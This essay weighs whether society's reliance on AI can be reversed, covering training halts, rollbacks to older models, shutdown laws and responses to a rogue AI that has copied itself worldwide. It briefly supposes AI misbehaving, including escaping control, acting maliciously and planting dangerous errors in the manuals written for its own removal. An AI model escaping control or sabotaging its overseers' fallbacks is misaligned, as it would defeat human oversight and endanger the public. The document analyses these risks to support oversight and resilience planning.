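Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending America's technological lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and hurting industry and financial markets. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, though they consider an unrestrained race a greater threat to freedom.

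The restrictions on research would directly affect fairly few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Some would have to change fields, and governments would interview them and keep track of their jobs. A center founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work is a precedent. The limits on chip research would affect more people, since the main hardware companies employ around a million, although most don't design chips.

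Investors could lose heavily even if every service continued. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center and expects future models to earn it $3 billion a year. After a halt, it can only run existing models, which earn $1 billion a year. The data center then takes ten years to pay for itself instead of a little over three, and AI chips typically last only a few years. The company's customers might benefit, because chips that had been training new models could run existing ones more cheaply.

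Other losses would grow over time. If each year of progress would have added 1 unit to the yearly benefits of AI, a training halt would lose 1 unit in its first year, 10 in its tenth and 55 over the decade. Those losing out would include patients who die of diseases that a later model might have helped to cure. A ten-year halt to all inference would lose those benefits and the services people already have, so the loss would always be greater than from a training halt of the same length. It would also provoke more anger, because people notice when a service disappears but rarely know what they would have had.

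A training halt wouldn't stop dependence on AI from deepening. Hospitals could keep adopting existing models and closing departments, and after five years those models might be much harder to give up. A government could use the same five years to rebuild fallbacks, but the halt wouldn't require it to.

### When a dangerous model already exists

Capping training doesn't protect against models already in use. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable of doing much to bring about superintelligence just by running. That judgment is harder to defend now, because the AI Futures Project estimates that AI is already speeding up one company's research. If running models can invent better training methods, a halt that leaves them running may not stay effective for long. Barnett counts models that can substantially speed up AI research as catastrophically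 dangerous, even if they couldn't do great harm directly.

The owner of a dangerous model could delete it but couldn't prove to a rival country that no copy remained. Companies train a frontier model by running many copies of its weights on different chips, and they save intermediate versions along the way. Tamper-proof records of the training would help, but someone might still extract the weights from the hardware, most easily the company itself. Barnett concludes that other states would at least have to monitor the company's inference and watch for anyone smuggling the weights out. Even then, someone might have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

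Inspectors could police inference by looking for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or by checking that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to find far smaller clusters than they would to police training. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the training cap, but their combined 1.28 terabytes of memory is enough for the weights of one of the leading open models. They could therefore run that model today without exceeding the treaty's limit for unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

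Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would oversee both the training and the running of AI from the start. Owners of AI chips would report how much computation they use, and the agency could lower the legal limit on computation as methods improved. Inspectors would then already be at work if a dangerous model appeared. But the agency would also have some control over services people use every day, so the proposal would probably meet more resistance than a cap on training alone.

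### Going back to an older or different model

If the danger comes from one model, a government could order a rollback, in which its users return to an earlier version or switch to another model. The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how much they would lose.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading models whose weights anyone can download with the first closed models on public sale to score as well. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. By this measure, an office that switched from the best closed model to Kimi would return to the performance it could have bought at the start of September. AI companies may have reached those scores earlier with private models, but that matters little to customers, who never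 had access to them.

Other estimates of the gap are somewhat higher. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of test questions and finds a gap of four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten when they are private. Developers can't easily train a model on questions they haven't seen, so the larger figure may be closer to what customers would notice. Still, even switching to models ten months behind would preserve most of what AI can do.

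But a few months of progress could matter a great deal for a particular job. Suppose the newest model misses 1% of strokes and the one before it misses 4%. A hospital that laid off its night radiologists when the miss rate fell below 2% could not safely return to the older model. At night, a rollback would be almost the same for the hospital as losing AI completely.

Connecting a different model can be easy. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Willison (2026) connected to the new model the same way he would to OpenAI's models, so he mainly had to supply a different address and password. The model cost the same as one of OpenAI's and half as much as one of Anthropic's. But Willison only asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. A hospital would have to check every program that receives the model's output, since a dose written in an unexpected format could cause an error or go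 unnoticed. Replacing a model that an organization already uses can take months, as it did when the Pentagon replaced Claude.

A rollback also fails if the old and new models share the flaw. The 2026 incidents suggest this is a real possibility, since they involved models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm, and an official thinks there is a 60% chance that the flaw behind it exists only in the newest model. Rolling back to an older model does 2 units of harm and removes 60% of the risk, so it is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above about 3%. Stopping all inference does 40 units of harm and removes all of the risk. If the only alternative were to do nothing, a full stop would be worthwhile above a probability of 40%. When a rollback is available, however, the full stop does an extra 38 units of harm and removes only the remaining 40%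 of the risk, so it is worthwhile only above 95%. Being able to roll back with little harm makes officials much more likely to act, but it also makes it harder to justify a full stop, the only measure that would work against a flaw the older models share.

Open models make rollback easier but a complete stop harder, because a hospital can keep its own copy, which no supplier can retire. Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't prevent people from using models whose weights are already public, and their treaty aims only to stop anyone from modifying them heavily. Some of these models can already do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report that the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

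### Measures against an AI that has already spread

Neither a training cap nor a rollback would stop a hostile AI that had copied itself to computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, considers what the United States could do at short notice in that case. It could try to shut down the internet, damage electronics by detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground, or release specialized AI programs to crowd out or destroy the hostile one.

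Vermeer doubts that any of these would work reliably. The internet has so many alternative routes that nobody could cut all of them quickly, and a capable AI might find ways around the damage. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet to coordinate. Nuclear explosions in space might wreck the power grid while doing little to computers inside solid buildings, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war. Specialized AI programs would do less damage, but they remain speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

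In the threshold formula, the loss from such a disaster (L) would be so large that even a terrible withdrawal cost might be acceptable. The greater doubt is about r, the share of the risk that the measure would remove. If a blackout did more to cripple people's defenses than to stop the AI, r would be negative, and the measure would make disaster more likely. Vermeer therefore puts most weight on preventing such a crisis and on planning a joint response with other countries that uses less destructive measures. Where officials can identify specific targets, for example, cutting power to a group of data centers would probably be better than attacking electronics everywhere.

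Most of the harm from these extreme measures would come from society's dependence on electricity and the internet, which is much older than its dependence on AI. Banks, traffic control, emergency services and factories all need networks. A country whose radiologists and payment clerks had kept up their skills would be hurt nearly as badly as one where they had lost them, because the scanners would have no power and the clerks couldn't send payments.

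## The case that reliance on AI will stay reversible

The fifth premise of the dependence argument, that nobody can bring the withdrawal cost back down in the time that remains, may be the weakest of the five. The corrected relearning times count against it, and Italian programmers adjusted to losing ChatGPT within days or weeks. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work to AI isn't a permanent loss as long as people can still make the decisions, replace the AI and reform the institutions that use it.

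Optimists offer several reasons to think people will keep those abilities. Organizations may adopt AI slowly, the public may push back, companies may pay for alternatives, AI itself may make it easier to stop relying on AI, and the law may require fallbacks.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations change more slowly than software.

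They find the longest delays where mistakes are most serious. They listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Its developers had tested it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

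Even outside such work, AI use can be widespread but light. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If adoption stays slow, regulators can learn from the first hospitals to use a system before the rest depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including automatic trading halts.

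Slow adoption also gives skilled staff time to retire. Suppose hospital staff work for 40 years, so 2.5% retire and are replaced each year. Assume also that new recruits learn to work without AI only at hospitals that haven't adopted it, and that nobody who has this skill loses it.

| Staff who can work without AI | All hospitals adopt over 5 years | All hospitals adopt over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
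| After 5 years | 94% | 98% |
| After 20 years | 56% | 75% |

Slow adoption leaves more staff able to work without AI on any given date. But when the last hospital adopts AI, 94% of staff can still work without it if adoption took five years, and only 75% if it took twenty. Slow adoption therefore helps if the danger depends on how capable AI has become by a certain year. It helps less if the danger arises only once AI is used everywhere, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks come mainly from deployment.

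Their history of electricity also gives some cause for concern. Electric power did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, when factory owners redesigned their buildings and work around it. Owners who had only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor could presumably have switched back, but this would have been much harder after they rebuilt their factories for electric production lines. Organizations could likewise gain the most from AI just as it becomes difficult to remove.

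Adoption of AI in 2026 has been uneven. Doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies still performed colonoscopies themselves, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. But the U.S. military had already built Claude into the planning of air strikes, and few uses of AI have graver consequences. One explanation is that outside regulators, such as the U.S. agency that approves medical devices, impose many of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe, while the Pentagon largely decides for itself which software to use.

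Software has changed fastest. By September, two years after the survey of working hours, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that their own profession was having to adapt first. He still considers the framework correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, breaks the pattern. Even then, he does not expect a laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

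In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organization to study these questions. The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organizational change will set the pace. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. AI can help researchers work faster without being able to replace them, so this result is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's progress.

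More important for the fifth premise, Kapoor and colleagues concede in the same essay that resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them, is the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Slow adoption gives people time to prepare fallbacks, but they still have to use that time.

*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes people's uptake of AI as so normal that it is boring. That may well be right, but it gives little reason to expect reliance on AI to stay reversible, because dependence probably comes most often from ordinary adoption.

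### Whether people would push back in time

Some critics doubt that people would let a slow loss of control continue to the end. They dispute papers such as *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which contrasts a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it is destroyed by a shock it could once have survived.

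Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos and propaganda have ruined public debate, and criminals can break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people stop trusting official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into wars. Earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that a local failure can now spread quickly around the world because societies are so closely connected.

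Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this account and *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit and colleagues leave out the ways in which societies resist. The argument runs as follows:

1. Both accounts extend current trends and treat people mostly as onlookers while technology changes their lives.
2. They describe feedback that makes the harm worse, such as job losses that weaken workers' influence, but none that slows it down.
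3. In reality, people act on what they believe a technology will do. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and it may fail even if it was sound.
4. Shared beliefs can lead to organized action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and people have already gone on hunger strike over AI or tried to sabotage its training data.
5. Countries have different laws and institutions, so they will adopt AI at different speeds and respond to it differently.
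6. The future is therefore more likely to branch, reverse or change abruptly than to slide smoothly toward disaster.

Jedlička adds that the expectation of superintelligence might provoke enough opposition to delay or prevent it. Jedlička calls this turning point a "social singularity". Predicting that humanity will lose control could then help prevent that from happening.

The criticism is partly unfair to both accounts. The explicit assumption that nothing will interrupt progress comes from a paper by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which Jedlička also discusses. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond with more surveillance. Kasirzadeh also recommends monitoring each sector for signs that problems are building up, which would be pointless if nobody could react. Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to intervene, and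 they say competition could overcome resistance.

But Jedlička is right that neither account examines resistance closely enough to show that it would fail. That is a good reason to doubt that dependence on AI would deepen smoothly, but a much weaker reason to expect people to react in time, because Jedlička doesn't estimate how quickly opposition would grow or how strong it would have to be.

Some of Jedlička's own evidence weakens the case for reversibility. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. A government that suppresses an uprising may become more secure. Events could also follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out. Jedlička also warns against assuming that societies will escape this trap because they have escaped others, since those that failed to escape may not have survived to be counted.

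Lock-in and attachment, two of the mechanisms that Jedlička says are missing, would make dependence worse. In one study, young children formed strong bonds within days with home robots that couldn't speak. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs or relationships depend on AI, defending it against those it has harmed. That bloc would resemble the people who depend on the companies in Critch's production web.

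Even a successful protest movement would need a replacement for the AI it switched off. Political will may return only after the people who could do the work have retired, but unions can unintentionally preserve a fallback by keeping such people employed. American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI when they went on strike in 2023, and a contract that protects writers' jobs also helps preserve the ability to write without AI.

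### Paying to avoid one supplier

Companies and governments have a selfish reason to preserve their ability to switch AI suppliers. A supplier that knows its customers can't leave can raise prices or change terms, so customers pay to keep an alternative available. After the Pentagon gave up Claude, its head of research and engineering said relying on a single model had been a mistake. Educated Guesswork (2026), in a draft on AI security policy, similarly argues that it is critical to have several trusted developers, including some that release open models.

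This makes it much easier to stop one company's AI, but a second AI supplier is no fallback in a general shutdown.

The same self-interest may not lead the bank to keep people who can work without AI. Suppose a month without AI would cost the bank $50 million. Each year there is a 5% chance that its supplier fails for a month, an expected loss of $2.5 million, so the bank pays $1 million a year for a second supplier. There is also a 1% chance each year that the government stops all advanced AI for a month. That adds an expected loss of only $0.5 million, so the bank lets go of the team that it would cost $3 million a year to keep in practice.

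The country might want the bank to choose differently. If the bank's customers and their employers would lose another $400 million during a month without payments, the total expected loss from a general shutdown is $4.5 million a year, which is more than the team costs. The bank ignores most of that loss because other people would bear it.

The bank's choice also affects how likely a shutdown is. If every bank lays off its team, the government will be more reluctant to stop AI. Each bank can then reasonably put the chance of a stop below 1%, which makes keeping the team look even more wasteful. Frequent outages give banks some reason to keep people in practice, but a bank that can wait out a two-hour outage doesn't need enough staff to operate without AI for a month.

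### Using AI to leave AI

AI might also make it easier to do without AI. It could write manuals for tasks people have stopped doing, set practice cases for trainees and rebuild an organization's older software. The mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues partly supports this idea, because the AI tutor that offered hints largely avoided the harm done by ordinary ChatGPT.

In the earlier example of hysteresis, a hospital would keep its AI until the price passed $13 million a year, because rebuilding its radiology team would cost $15 million. If AI tutors cut the cost of rebuilding to $5 million, the hospital would switch back once the price passed $11 million. It would have a stronger bargaining position with its supplier, and a government that wanted to pay for the rebuilding would need a third as much money.

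But people have to do this work before they switch the AI off, and they have to trust it to help with its own removal. Educated Guesswork notes that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk of a model misbehaving, and that even a model running on an organization's own computers may act maliciously if an untrusted developer trained it. People who want to stop an AI because they suspect it of deception also have reason to distrust the manuals it wrote.

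People can test a manual by following it with the AI off. Suppose it covers 1,000 procedures for running a power grid and the AI has put a dangerous error in five of them. If engineers test 100 procedures at random, they have about a 41% chance of trying at least one of the five. If they test 500, the chance is 97%. Finding one error would be enough to make them check the rest. However, some procedures, such as restarting the grid after a total blackout, are very hard to rehearse.

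An organization can reduce this problem by asking a different company's model, or an older model it trusts, to write the manual. If those models might share the flaw, people would have to check everything themselves or use records made before the models existed. Organizations would therefore do better to save manuals and recordings of experienced staff now, while they have little reason to suspect the AI and can still ask the people who did the work.

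Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organizations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, which is one reason they expect AI to take over slowly. This lack of written knowledge also makes it harder for AI to teach people a job after the last experienced worker has left. Better teaching also doesn't help much where the workload has grown too large for the staff to handle.

### Laws that keep fallbacks alive

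A law could require every bank in the country to keep such a team, which would make paying for one less of a competitive burden. Montana nearly adopted such a law for critical infrastructure in 2025.

As introduced, Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone who used AI to control a critical facility to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The operator would also have had to consider possible disruption when carrying out a full shutdown, have a fallback that would keep the facility running without AI, and review and test its plans every year. These rules would have made a shutdown technically possible and helped to keep it feasible.

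The Montana Legislature's amended version of the bill then replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the title with "a risk management policy". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that legislators removed the requirement to be able to disable the AI. The resulting section of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires operators to write a reasonable policy that considers recognized standards. They can write it after they start using the AI, and a plan prepared under federal rules can take its place. The section doesn't mention human control, fallbacks or tests.

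Even people who follow these laws can miss what changed between the bill and the law. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* says that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review, but that describes the original bill rather than the law.

The rest of the Montana law could make a shutdown harder. It protects a "right to compute", which requires new limits on AI to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to protect public health or safety. A court might accept that a shutdown met this test in an emergency, but the state would have to justify it, and computer owners would have grounds to sue.

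California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to have a shutdown capability before they began training a large model, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). According to the California Assembly's analysis, operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model.

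The bill's caution about disrupting infrastructure also applied to developers, who can't give a hospital a fallback. Unless the hospital was required to have one, that caution might have given the developer a reason to leave a dangerous model running.

Newer state bills are mostly weaker than Montana's original proposal. The Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392* would require risk management policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls, and New Hampshire and South Carolina are considering their own right-to-compute bills. California's S.B. 1011 came closer to protecting a fallback. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), it would have required utilities to test high-risk systems before relying on them and to maintain a process for qualified staff to change or override automated decisions. Staff who can tell when a decision is wrong probably know at least part of the job.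 But LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the bill went to the Senate's inactive file in May at a senator's request.

Montana's law doesn't require operators to file or publish their policies, so outsiders can't easily check whether those policies exist. Untested plans may already be a problem under the European Union's rules on leaving digital suppliers. A law that required annual drills, with results sent to a regulator, would be much harder to satisfy with a written plan alone.

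Montana's original bill set out its shutdown and fallback duties in three short paragraphs, so such a law is not hard to draft. This supports the optimists' claim that dependence is avoidable, but the amendments show how easily legislators can drop the protection before anyone has felt the need for it. Societies have given up entrenched technologies, including leaded gasoline and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but they usually had a substitute.

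### What would change each side's mind

Growth in the number of AI users is consistent with both views, and so is an organization switching smoothly from one model to another, so neither should change anyone's mind. A single impressive or disappointing model shouldn't count for much either. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, calls it strange that some readers came to share their view because GPT-5 was disappointing.

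An optimist should worry if hospitals and power companies began to close their fallbacks within two or three years of adopting AI, and regulators allowed it. That would show that the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor rely on don't work where they matter most. Recursive self-improvement would be another reason to reconsider, as Narayanan accepts, especially if organizations adopted new systems faster than they could learn how the old ones failed. The optimist should also worry if voters kept asking for restraint while legislators kept removing requirements to keep fallbacks from bills, because that would show that public pressure doesn't have the effect Jedlička expects.

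A pessimist should be reassured if an essential service ran for several months without AI after years of using it for most of its work. The service would have to do this without switching to another AI model or borrowing staff who would be needed elsewhere in a national shutdown. It would be even more reassuring if companies began paying for such fallbacks because a law required them, and regulators published test results showing that the fallbacks worked.

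The two sides could agree on a test in advance. For example, a power company could run one region without AI for three months in 2028, train its engineers every year, and repeat the trial in 2031 after AI has taken over more of the grid. If the region has fewer blackouts in the second trial and the training costs little, the pessimist should give up the fifth premise for power grids. If it has more blackouts despite the training, the optimist should stop assuming that the company could stop using AI whenever it needed to.
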